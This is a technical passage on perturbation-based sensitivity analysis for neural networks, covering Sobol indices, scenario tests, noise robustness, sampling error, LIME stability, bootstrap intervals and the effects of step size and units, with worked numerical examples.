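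### Shares of the output's variance

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. They split the function into an average, a part for each variable alone, a part for each pair, and so on. If the inputs are independent, the variances of these parts add up to the variance of the output. A variable's first-order index is the share that it explains alone, and its total index also includes every interaction in which it takes part:

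first-order index = variance of the average output given the variable / variance of the output

total index = average variance that remains when all other variables are known / variance of the output

In samples A to D, x1 is 0 or 1, x2 is 2 or −2, and every combination occurs once. The outputs 0, 1, 0 and −1 have a variance of 0.5.

| Variable | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.5 |
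| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing x1 alone doesn't help to predict the output, because the output averages zero for either value of x1. x2 alone explains half the variance. The other half comes from their interaction and counts towards both variables' total indices. A gap between a variable's total and first-order indices always indicates an interaction.

A common way to compute both indices is with Jansen's estimators, which *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) writes out in full. The analyst draws two independent sets of N inputs, P and Q. For each variable, a third set H copies Q but takes that variable's values from P. If P, Q and H also stand for the network's outputs on these sets,

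first-order index ≈ 1 − mean((P − H)²) / (2 × variance)

total index ≈ mean((Q − H)²) / (2 × variance).

P and H share only the variable under study, while Q and H differ only in that variable. The second formula is therefore the mean squared output change under unrestricted replacement, divided by twice the output variance. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) gives the same identity as an integral. The squared scores in earlier sections were therefore total indices in another form. In the ten-variable test with independent inputs, for example, the score of 0.375 for x10 corresponds to 23% of the variance of the true function.

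Computing all the indices together takes N(p + 2) runs, as *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared several of the many formulas for the total index while randomly varying the test function, the number of runs and other settings. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate both for ranking variables and for recovering the true index values.

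Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, computed Sobol indices for a network with eight inputs and ten hidden units that predicts diabetes. They increased the sample size from 128 to 65,536 points before settling on glucose, body mass index and age as the leading variables. When they retrained the network on those three plus insulin, its accuracy on test patients was about 80%, compared with 82.5% for the original network and 69% for one trained on the other four variables. This supports the ranking, but only indirectly, because it required retraining.

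Miao and Matveev consider the method impractical for large image networks. The sum of the total indices, called the mean dimension, is easier to estimate. It is the average number of variables involved in each share of the variance. In the table above it is 1.5, because half the variance comes from a single variable and half from a pair. In *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, Hoyt and Owen (2020) estimated it for a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. It ranged from 1.35 to 2.0 across the network's scores for the ten digits. Single pixels and small groups therefore account for most of the variation when pixels vary independently, which they don't in real images.

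Derivatives can be used to compute an upper bound on the total index with little computation. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total index is at most the mean squared derivative divided by the product of π² and the output variance. Francom and Nachtsheim computed such bounds for the metal model with 200 runs. The bounds correctly showed that two inputs contributed nothing, but the bound for the most important input was 1.6, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. Yue and Ökten replace the derivatives with differences over larger steps. In their experiments, this identified the influential variables more reliably when the function was noisy, but made little difference when it was not.

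The procedure also works for groups of variables, such as sets of sensor readings. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) show this for permutation importance. They shuffle a whole group together and record the increase in error. To measure what the group contributes alone, they use a model with no useful inputs as the baseline.

When inputs are correlated, the total variance no longer splits into separate variances. Francom and Nachtsheim suggest using Shapley values instead, because these still add up to the total variance. With independent inputs, Shapley values divide each interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved, which would give x1 a quarter of the variance in the example and x2 three-quarters.

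The delta index measures how much the whole distribution of outputs, not just its variance, changes when one input is fixed. Switching the output from probabilities to log-odds doesn't affect the delta index but can change Sobol indices a lot. When Francom and Nachtsheim used the delta index on the metal model, input 7 replaced input 3 as the second most influential input.

### What happens under a named scenario

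An analyst may want to test a specific change, such as a new treatment. The perturbation rule is then a function s that makes this change to the relevant variables, and the summary is the signed mean of f(s(x)) − f(x). Bias audits of language models use this design when they change only the name on a job application.

In *PerioTwin-DeltaCRED*, Yadalam (2026) ran four scenarios on a model that predicted the probability of a poor response to gum disease treatment. The records of 500 patients at a dental college in Chennai included each patient's age, sex, diabetes, hypertension, disease stage and treatment. Yadalam tested several kinds of model and got the best result from logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds. The table gives the average change for 100 test patients and includes a corrected version of the last scenario.

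| Scenario | Mean change in predicted probability of a poor response |
|---|---|
| Add laser therapy to deep cleaning | −0.0979 |
| Diabetes changed from "yes" to "no" | −0.0075 |
| Hypertension changed from "yes" to "no" | −0.0176 |
| Gum pockets 0.5 mm shallower | +0.0689 |
| Gum pockets 0.5 mm shallower and attachment loss 0.555 mm smaller | +0.0003 |

Shallower pockets should not make a patient's outlook worse. The odd result arose because pocket depth and attachment loss (how far the gum has come away from the tooth) had a correlation of 0.83, and the scenario changed only one of them. Yadalam used a regression to estimate how much attachment loss usually changes when pockets are 0.5 mm shallower. When the scenario changed both variables together, the effect disappeared. A scenario therefore has to specify what happens to related variables as well as the one it is named after.

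The averages for diabetes and hypertension look small partly because only 28 of the 100 test patients had diabetes and only 37 had hypertension. If those averages count patients without the condition as zeros, the average change among patients who had it is −0.027 for diabetes and −0.048 for hypertension.

The largest change was for laser therapy, but this is not evidence that the laser works. Clinicians chose who received it, so the two treatment groups may have differed in ways the records don't show. A model with only disease stage and attachment loss ranked the patients as well as the full model, so the treatment variable added little to the predictions. Yadalam describes the scenarios as projections of the fitted model, not estimates of a treatment's effect.

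### How much noise the predictions withstand

Because measurements are never exact, a user may want to know how much input error a network can tolerate. To find out, the analyst adds random noise to all the numerical variables at once and increases it until the predictions become too poor to use.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, plot how much a network's error grows as its inputs get noisier. At noise level σ, they add normally distributed noise to each input variable, with a standard deviation of σ times the variable's own. They compute the network's mean squared error on the noisy inputs, repeat this many times with fresh noise, and find the value that the error stays below in 95% of the repeats. The height of the curve at σ is this value divided by the error without noise. A height of 2 means that the noise no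 more than doubled the error in 95% of the repeats.

| Network's task | Noise level at which the bound reaches twice the original error |
|---|---|
| US cancer death rate by year | 0.05 |
| Flu vaccination rate by country | 0.07 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | Not reached at 1.00 |

The heart disease network looks the most robust, possibly because 19 of its 28 inputs are categorical and received no noise. It also had the largest original error of the three classification networks, which makes its error harder to double. At a noise level of 1, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.21 for heart disease, less than twice the original, and about 0.11 for breast cancer, five times the original. For comparing prediction quality, the errors themselves are more useful than their relative increases.

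Levene and Harris also propose a robustness index for comparing curves. It rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so it ignores how large the error becomes. It measures only how early or late a network's errors grow relative to their own maximum, which is rarely what a user wants to know. The index ranks the cancer death network first and the digit network last, even though the cancer death network's error doubles at the lowest noise level in the table and its fitted curve levels off at 242 times the original error.

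### Cost and reuse

The amount of computation depends on how many variables the analyst changes together and how many values each one takes. The table's figures are based on 20 input variables and, except for the Morris method, 500 base samples.

| Design | Network runs |
|---|---|
| Morris method, 20 starting points | 420 |
| Four scenarios | 2,500 |
| One fixed shift of each variable | 10,500 |
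| Sobol indices with Jansen's estimators | 11,000 |
| Curves with 10 values per variable | 100,500 |
| Second differences for all 190 pairs, one reference per sample | 105,500 |
| Noise curve with 20 levels and 100 repeats | 1,000,500 |

For the response curves, the network runs once on each of the 500 base samples and once on each of the 500 × 20 × 10 synthetic inputs. An analyst who stores all 100,500 outputs, which take up less than a megabyte for a network with one output, can answer many later questions without running the network again. Löwe and colleagues used a decision tree to find subsets of warm and cool days by regrouping output changes they had already computed, and *REPID* regroups whole curves in the same way. An analyst can also average the stored outputs separately for patients over 80, for women, and for patients the network got wrong.

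Stored outputs can be reused for a subset of patients only if the rule for choosing new values did not depend on the subset. Ten fixed ages meet this condition because they give the same synthetic inputs whichever group a patient belongs to. If the new ages came from other patients in the hospital, the stored outputs can't show what happens when the ages come only from patients over 80, unless the analyst recorded each value's source and enough values came from that group. A step of one standard deviation causes a similar problem, because the standard deviation within a subset is usually different. It helps to store the raw outputs for every class, along with the new values and their sources, rather than only the averages.

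Stored curves can provide Sobol indices if the inputs are independent and the grid values are equally likely. The variance along each curve, averaged over the samples and divided by the output variance, estimates the total index. The variance along the average curve, divided by the output variance, estimates the first-order index. Second differences for a chosen pair of variables need new runs, except where two base samples happen to differ in only one variable, as A and C do because they share the same x1 and x3 values. New runs are also needed to test scenarios that change several variables or to add noise to all the inputs, because no stored input contains those combinations.

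First-order indices can be estimated from existing samples, without synthetic inputs. The analyst sorts the samples into bins by the value of one variable, then divides the variance of the bins' average outputs by the total output variance. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) develops this approach for networks built in analog hardware, where the analyst can't set the inputs freely. Bin averages differ slightly by chance, so with 500 samples in ten equal bins, even a variable with no effect has an estimated index of about 0.018 on average. The method therefore includes a check for indices that are too small to distinguish from zero. When variables are correlated, each variable's estimated index also reflects the effects of the others.

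Designs can save runs by sharing outputs between comparisons. The simplest way to estimate total indices uses two new runs for every output change. A radial design compares all p changes with the same starting point, and a design called winding stairs changes one variable after another without going back, so most runs are used in two comparisons. Both designs need about half as many runs as the simplest method. Hoyt and Owen found winding stairs best for the digit network, but when runs are shared, one unusual run affects several comparisons. For functions that multiply their inputs, using new runs each time can be more efficient if extreme values are common. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same finite-difference approach to study what causes interactions in networks.

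### Asking too many questions

Once the outputs are saved, answering another question takes almost no extra computation, but each additional question makes chance findings more likely, as in the search for subsets. Twenty variables and their 190 pairs already make 210 tests. If none of the effects were real, about ten would still appear significant at the 5% level. Repeating the tests in five subsets would raise that number to about 50.

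A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 210 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00024. In an example by Molnar and colleagues, the number of variables wrongly declared important grew considerably with the size of the dataset's input space, but only modestly after this correction. However, the correction also makes real but weak effects harder to detect.

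The correction must cover every question the analyst tried, including those left out of the final paper. If nobody kept count, the analyst can check the most interesting result on new base samples. Recomputing a second difference for 500 new samples takes only 2,000 runs.

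## Random error in the averages

An analyst who repeats a calculation on new base samples will get a slightly different estimate, even with the same network and perturbation rule. The samples differ, and rules such as noise and permutation also draw new values at random. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies across such repetitions. Changing the rule can also shift the estimate, but the standard error doesn't measure that shift.

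### Two sources of error in one mean

Suppose the analyst picks n base samples independently and perturbs each of them K times. The output change for sample i on draw k is

Δ(i, k) = m + a(i) + e(i, k).

Here m is the mean the analyst wants to estimate, a(i) is the difference between sample i's own average and m, and e(i, k) is the luck of a single draw. The overall average is then m plus the mean of n values of a and the mean of nK values of e. The variance of a mean of independent values is their variance divided by how many there are, so

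variance of the estimate = σb²/n + σw²/(nK),

where σb is the standard deviation between samples and σw is the standard deviation within a sample. The standard error is the square root of this variance. The table uses σb = 0.3 and σw = 0.6, and counts one run for each base sample and one for each draw.

| Base samples (n) | Draws per sample (K) | Network runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.095 |
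| 50 | 20 | 1,050 | 0.046 |
| 50 | No limit | No limit | 0.042 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.047 |
| 525 | 1 | 1,050 | 0.029 |

Extra draws reduce only the second term. Twenty draws per sample halve the error, but no number of draws can bring it below 0.042, because the 50 samples may not be typical. Perturbing 200 samples once each is almost as accurate as perturbing 50 samples 20 times each, and takes less than half as many runs.

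An analyst with plenty of data should therefore use most of the available computation for new base samples. If the analyst studies p variables and reuses each base output for all of them, the best K for a given number of runs is (σw/σb)/√p. With these standard deviations, the best K is 2 for one variable and 0.45 for 20 variables. Because K can't be less than 1, one draw per sample is best for 20 variables.

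More draws are worthwhile when no more base samples are available, as in a small subset. They also help when the samples are the entire group of interest, such as the 50 patients now on a ward. In that second case the first term disappears, and 20 draws per patient give a standard error of 0.019.

To estimate the standard error from real results, the analyst averages the K output changes for each sample, takes the standard deviation of these n averages and divides it by √n. This estimate includes both terms. Treating all nK output changes as independent underestimates the standard error. For 50 samples with 20 draws each, it would give about 0.021 instead of 0.046.

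The base samples may not be independent either. In *A Physics-Informed Hybrid Forward-Inverse Machine Learning Framework for High-Dimensional Sparse Recipe Reconstruction* (2026), 212 observations came from 85 recipes. Observations of the same recipe are likely to resemble each other, so the researchers resampled whole recipes to get intervals for permutation importance.

### Using the same draws for every variable

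To find out whether variable A matters more than variable B, the analyst needs the standard error of the difference between their scores:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Suppose two scores differ by 0.15 and each has a standard error of 0.095. If the analyst estimated them on separate samples, their covariance is zero and the standard error of the difference is 0.134, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the analyst used the same samples and draws for both, and the scores have a correlation of 0.8 as a result, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.06, and the difference is 2.5 times its standard error.

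For permutation, using the same draws means taking the new values of A and B from the same other sample. For noise, it means using the same random numbers, scaled to each variable. An unusual sample then tends to raise or lower both scores together, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. If the two scores move in opposite directions, sharing draws makes the comparison less precise. The analyst can check this by looking at the spread of the differences across samples. *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) applies the same principle to several quality measures for simplified tree models, computing all of them on identical shuffled data to compare them.

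### The instability of LIME

Much of the research on random error in perturbation methods began with LIME, which fits a simple model to random inputs near one case. With only one case, base samples can't vary, so all the error in a repeated run comes from the random inputs.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured this error on a breast cancer dataset with 30 variables. They trained a random forest, chose one test patient, and ran LIME 100 times with 1,000 synthetic points per run. Each run selected five variables, but only three appeared consistently, and their order varied.

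LIME's method of selecting variables makes the problem worse. It usually picks them one at a time, choosing the variable most correlated with what the simple model has not yet explained. When two candidates are nearly tied, which one it picks depends on chance, and that choice affects every later step.

S-LIME adds a test to each step. If c1 and c2 are the two highest correlations, estimated from n points, S-LIME accepts the leader only if

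c1 − c2 > Z × √(2V/n),

where V is the variance of the difference for a single point, including the covariance term, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because both the original run and a future repeat contain random error. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many points it would need, generates them and starts again. A lead half as large as required calls for four times as many points, because the error shrinks with the square root of n. An upper limit on n stops the search when two variables really are tied.

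Zhou and colleagues also tested a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 inputs. They ran each method 20 times on two patients and compared the selected inputs using the Jaccard index, which is 1 when the selections are identical.

| Inputs compared | LIME, patient 1 | S-LIME, patient 1 | LIME, patient 2 | S-LIME, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
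| Top 1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

With ordinary LIME, only about a third of the pairs of runs agreed on the most important input. S-LIME could use up to 100,000 points instead of 1,000, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of a larger and better-planned sample. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few variables may describe a recurrent network poorly, even if repeated runs give consistent results.

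BayesLIME starts from the accuracy the user wants. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, give each coefficient of LIME's simple model a credible interval, a range that contains the true coefficient with a stated probability. The user chooses a margin W and a confidence level, and the method makes a first fit with a small number S of perturbations. The number still needed is

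G = 4s² / (π × (W/z)²) − S,

where s² is the weighted squared error of the first fit, π is the average weight of the perturbations and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With s² = 0.1, π = 0.5, W = 0.05 and S = 200, the method needs about 1,030 more. Halving the margin would quadruple the total.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by comparing fits from 100 perturbations with fits from 10,000. Across 13 sets of cases, the 95% intervals contained the values from the larger fits 91% to 97% of the time. For images of a handwritten 4, the number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest accuracy setting and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. Any fixed default would therefore be larger than some images need and far too small for others.

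In the basic loop, with one draw per sample and the standard deviations used earlier, a single output change has a standard deviation of 0.67. A 95% margin of error of 0.05 therefore requires (1.96 × 0.67/0.05)², or about 690, base samples.

### Intervals and separable scores

A 95% confidence interval for a mean is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. The interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, a share called its coverage, but for some importance scores nobody had checked this. One such score is SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's overall performance among its variables. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) therefore left the existing SAGE intervals out of *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores.

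*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for a conditional version of SAGE, using the standard deviation of the per-sample scores divided by √n. In simulations with 500 samples and five independent variables, coverage was between 91% and 96%. When two variables had a correlation of 0.9, their coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not improve it. Gnasso recommends scoring such variables as a group or estimating the error by resampling.

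Gnasso also corrects a bias in any score that squares an average of random draws. Suppose a sample's true average change is 0 but single draws have a standard deviation of 0.6. The average of 20 draws is rarely exactly 0, so its square averages 0.6²/20 = 0.018. Adding base samples does not remove this bias, because every sample has it. Gnasso splits the draws in half, averages each half and multiplies the two averages. Their chance errors are independent, so the product is correct on average.

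Comparing separate intervals is an awkward way to check a ranking. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test the order directly. Their procedure tests whether the top variable's true score is higher than all the others', then tests the second variable against those below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. A separate test checks whether the top K variables are the right set, in any order. The tests account for the fact that the top variable may have ranked first partly by luck.

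Goldwasser and Hooker applied the tests to Shapley values for neural networks trained on five datasets. In the German credit data, with a 5% error rate, they could not confirm even the top variable for more than a quarter of the applicants.

They also estimate how many samples are needed to confirm an order:

n = (z / gap)² × (variance of A + variance of B).

For a gap of 0.05 between two variables whose single-sample scores have a standard deviation of 0.67, this gives about 1,380 samples. With shared draws and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference replaces the sum of the two variances, and about 280 samples are enough. At either sample size, the test succeeds only about half the time, because the gap measured in a new sample is as likely to be below 0.05 as above it. Doubling the number of samples raises the chance of success to about 79%.

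Adding samples until an ordinary significance test succeeds makes a false positive more likely, because each test is another chance of one. To avoid this, Goldwasser and Hooker either use a test designed for repeated checking or discard the old samples for the two variables before testing them again.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure how much the scores of different variables overlap. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same case and estimate the distribution of each variable's scores. The distance between two distributions is 1 minus the ratio of the area they share to the total area they cover. A ranking is "k-stable" if every pair among its top k variables has a distance of at least 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the means must be at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

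In tests on four datasets, SHAP usually had more separable scores than LIME. For a random forest trained on mobile phone data, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in 96% of cases, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's in 16%. None of the four model types tested was a neural network. The measure describes the spread of single runs, so more perturbations per run can make the same method look more stable. Conti and colleagues point out that a method with a low k may still describe the model faithfully.

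### Training the network again

All these calculations treat the network as fixed. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) lists training and the choice of model as further sources of uncertainty. An auditor of a bank's loan network can ignore both because the bank uses that particular network, but a scientist who wants to know what such networks generally learn from the data has to account for them.

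Even with the same training data, the random starting weights and the order of the training samples can change the result. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), researchers trained models repeatedly with different random seeds and compared their SHAP rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On data from elite leagues, the average correlation was 0.909 for neural networks and 0.990 for random forests. The neural networks were much more consistent than the 50 that de Oña and Garrido trained on the bus passengers' answers.

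Sensitivity estimates can vary widely between trained networks even when predictions vary little. For *Personalized breathing recommendations for anxiety relief*, Zhuo (2026) trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds and data order, and tested them on 50 synthetic inputs. For every output, the standard deviation across networks was less than 10% of the mean. But suppose the networks recommend breathing in for an average of 5.0 seconds for one input and 5.2 for another, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If the two outputs vary independently, the difference of 0.2 seconds has a standard deviation of 0.28, so some networks will give it the opposite sign.

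Training on different data adds more variation. Ideally, each network would have its own new dataset, but usually the analyst has to divide one dataset in different ways. The networks then share much of their training data, so their estimates look more alike than they should. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio for the average over k refits:

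variance of the average = (1/k + c) × variance among the k estimates,

where c is the number of test samples divided by the number of training samples. With 15 refits and a 90/10 split, the correction makes the standard error 63% larger. The term c does not shrink as k grows, because more refits do not add new data.

Golchian and Wright repeated their simulations 1,000 times and found that uncorrected intervals generally had poor coverage. In datasets with missing values, filling each gap with a single guess made the intervals too narrow, because the analysis then treated the guesses as real measurements. Filling the gaps several times with different plausible values brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The models were linear regressions and boosted trees, so the exact coverage may differ for neural networks.

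### Bootstrapping each source

The bootstrap estimates random error by repeatedly resampling the data. To bootstrap the base samples, the analyst:

1. stores the output changes for every base sample
2. picks n samples at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all
3. recomputes the score
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more
5. takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

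Bootstrap resampling takes no new network runs. For a plain mean it gives almost the same answer as the standard error formula, but it also works for ratios, relative scores and rankings. All the results from one sample must stay together when resampling. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) applies the method to Sobol indices by resampling pairs of inputs, and widens the interval to include the error from using a faster substitute for the original simulation.

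To separate the sources of error, the analyst varies one thing at a time.

| Source of error | What varies | What stays fixed | New training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The K stored draws within each sample, resampled | Network and base samples | No |
| Base samples | Whole samples with their draws, resampled | Network | No |
| Random seed | Starting weights and order of the training data | Training data, base samples and draws | Yes |
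| Training data | Training samples, resampled | Seed, base samples and draws | Yes |

The second row also includes the error from the draws. In the example with 50 samples and 20 draws each, the first row would give a standard error of about 0.019 and the second about 0.046. Subtracting the square of the first from the square of the second and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.042 from the samples alone. The base samples should come from data that none of the networks saw in training.

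Suppose retraining with new seeds gives estimates with a standard deviation of 0.08. If an estimate from one network is used to measure what such networks typically learn, its total error is √(0.046² + 0.08²), or about 0.092. Using four times as many base samples lowers this error only to 0.083, whereas averaging the estimates from ten networks lowers it to 0.053. For an auditor interested in only one network, the error is 0.046, and training more networks would not help.

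### Stable values and stable rankings

A ranking can be reliable even when the scores are imprecise. If three variables score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, each with a standard error of 0.1, their order is fairly secure, but the middle score could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) tested how five settings of a sensitivity method affected its performance. At a base size of 4,096, the ranking of the settings had converged by the paper's criteria, but the larger sensitivity indices still had 95% intervals up to 0.18 wide, above the 0.05 limit for convergence.

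When variables are nearly tied, their ranking can change between runs even if their scores are accurate. Scores of 0.500 and 0.501 may both be accurate to within 0.01 and still swap ranks in half the runs. An analyst deciding which variables to drop can ignore such a swap unless the cut-off falls between the two variables. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) uses two indices for this reason. One measures how many of the selected variables two runs share, and the other compares the coefficients the runs give the same variable.

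Two rankings can be highly correlated but disagree about the most important variable. With ten variables, swapping the top two lowers the Spearman correlation only from 1 to 0.988. Reporting how often each variable ranks first or in the top three across bootstrap repeats is more informative than a single correlation.

Some variables also need more samples than others. *Bayesian inference of numerical modeling-based morphodynamics* (2025) bootstrapped sensitivity indices 100 times for a simulated dam break. The number of samples needed for stable estimates depended on the input and the location in the flow, and all the indices had settled by about 7,000 samples. An analyst who checks only the highest-ranked variable may therefore stop sampling too early for the others.

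## How the choice of perturbation changes the result

Using more base samples makes an average more precise but doesn't change what it measures. In samples A and B of the example network, adding 1 to x1 gives a mean change of 1 per unit, while adding 3 gives only 0.5. More samples with the same values would leave both means unchanged.

### Step size

When x2 = 2, the output equals x1 until x1 reaches 2, and then stays at 2. The table shows how this affects the results for steps of different sizes.

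| Step in x1 | Change at A | Change at B | Mean change | Mean change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +2 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 | 0.75 |
| +3 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| +6 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 | 0.25 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.5 | 0.83 |

The direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size, because the output can fall further than it can rise. In the data x1 is always 0 or 1, and the output levels off outside that range, so the data can't show whether the real quantity levels off too. An analyst who wants the slope near the real samples should report 1 per unit. Someone who plans to raise x1 by 3 needs the total change of 1.5, with a warning that it relies on extrapolation.

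Scholbeck and colleagues show that a long step can cause a large error by leaving the training data. They trained a random forest to predict x² plus some noise from points spread evenly between −5 and 5. With a step of 1, a tenth of the points land beyond 5. The true change from 4.5 to 5.5 is 10, but the forest predicts a rise of at most 5 because it can only average target values from its training data, which reach about 25 at the edge. They advise leaving out base samples that already lie outside the data and shortening any step that would leave it. However, if some steps are shortened from 1 to 0.3, the average over all steps no longer measures the effect of either step size.

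Very short steps can miss an effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), whose slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A small step from there makes x seem unimportant, but moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.993.

The Morris method has the same difficulty. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) points out that the method's elementary effects approximate slopes using a large step. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) uses a step of 1/100 in an example with four variables. The scores of the three variables with non-linear effects depend on the step unless it is small enough, while the score of the purely linear variable is the same for every step.

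One response is to treat sensitivity as a curve instead of a number. A variogram, a tool from spatial statistics, gives half the mean squared difference between the outputs at two points a distance h apart. The software package described in *sensobol* (2021) computes sensitivity from variograms, which show how sensitivity varies with h. To get a single score, an analyst can integrate the variogram from zero to some fraction of the variable's range, or read it at one distance, as *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) does with h = 0.1. Either way, the analyst still has to choose a scale. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) raises this objection, questioning which of the several variogram scores a decision-maker should use and what "importance" means for each. The full curve avoids this problem but is harder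 to summarise.

### What random noise measures

Adding noise may look like a neutral way to perturb an input, but the result depends on how the analyst summarises it. Suppose the network is smooth and the analyst adds noise ε, with mean zero and variance s², to a variable with value v. A Taylor expansion gives the output change as

Δ = f′ε + ½f″ε² + smaller terms,

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to that variable. Averaging over many draws of ε removes the first term, because ε averages zero, and replaces ε² with s²:

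mean(Δ) ≈ ½s²f″.

Squaring Δ before averaging gives a different result, because the leading term is now (f′ε)², which is never negative:

mean(Δ²) ≈ s²(f′)².

The signed mean therefore measures curvature, and the mean squared change measures slope. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, derive the link between noise and squared slopes and use it to justify weighting inputs by squared slopes in their method for explaining image classifiers. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) approximates the mean absolute change as the mean size of the noise times the mean absolute slope.

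The table applies normally distributed noise with s = 0.1 to two simple functions.

| Function and starting value | Slope | Second derivative | Mean signed change | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5v, any v | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| v², v = 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| v², v = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The strong linear effect, 5v, has a signed mean of exactly zero because equally likely rises and falls cancel. Ranking variables by the signed mean would put 5v below v² at v = 0, even though v² is flat there.

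The signed mean is useful for measuring how measurement error biases the average prediction. If a thermometer's errors average zero, a network that computes 5v is still right on average, but one that computes v² is 0.01 too high on average. Such a small bias is hard to measure because the slope term dominates each draw. At v = 3, just reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 3,600 draws. Using every draw twice, once as +ε and once as −ε, cancels the slope term and makes the curvature much easier to measure.

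ReLU networks need more care because they consist of linear pieces joined at bends. Away from the bends f″ is zero, and so is the signed mean if the noise is too small to reach a bend. At a bend the second derivative doesn't exist. In the example network, with x2 = 2 as before, the output stops rising at x1 = 2. For a sample at that point, positive noise in x1 leaves the output unchanged and negative noise lowers it by the size of the noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a signed mean of −0.20. Halving the noise halves this figure, whereas the formula for smooth networks would divide it by four. Myana and colleagues extend their theory to ReLU networks by averaging the network's output over a little Gaussian noise, which produces a smooth function very close to the original.

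Both formulas are approximations for small noise, so dividing the mean squared change by s² does not give a squared slope that is independent of the noise. For example, the true squared slope of v² at v = 0 is zero, but the ratio is 0.03 with s = 0.1 and 3 with s = 1. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), which perturbs the random noise from which a model generates a robot's actions, also warns that dividing by the size of the perturbation does not remove the non-linear part of its own score.

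*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows mathematically that the best importance scores depend on how the inputs are perturbed. The scores are evaluated by how accurately they predict the output changes that a given kind of perturbation causes. For ever smaller steps in one variable at a time, the best possible scores are the slopes. Other perturbations lead to other best scores, including Shapley values. Two analysts who perturb the inputs differently can therefore get different scores, even if both sets are the best possible for the perturbation used.

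### Units and scaling

To compare two variables, an analyst has to decide which changes count as equally large. Suppose a network computes a risk score for hospital patients. The score rises by 0.5 for each extra heartbeat per minute and by 5 for each extra degree Celsius of body temperature. Across the patients, the standard deviation is 10 beats per minute for heart rate and 0.2 °C for temperature. The instruments are typically wrong by 2 beats per minute and 0.1 °C.

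| Size of the step | Effect of heart rate | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.5 | 5 |
| One unit, with temperature in °F | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| One standard deviation | 5 | 1 |
| One typical measurement error | 1 | 0.5 |

Temperature has ten times the effect of heart rate per unit, but heart rate has five times the effect of temperature per standard deviation, even though the network and the patients are the same in every row. The per-unit figures are useful to a doctor who can lower a fever by a known number of degrees. Perturbing each input by its standard deviation is better for explaining why scores differ between patients, and perturbing it by its measurement error is better for deciding which instrument to improve.

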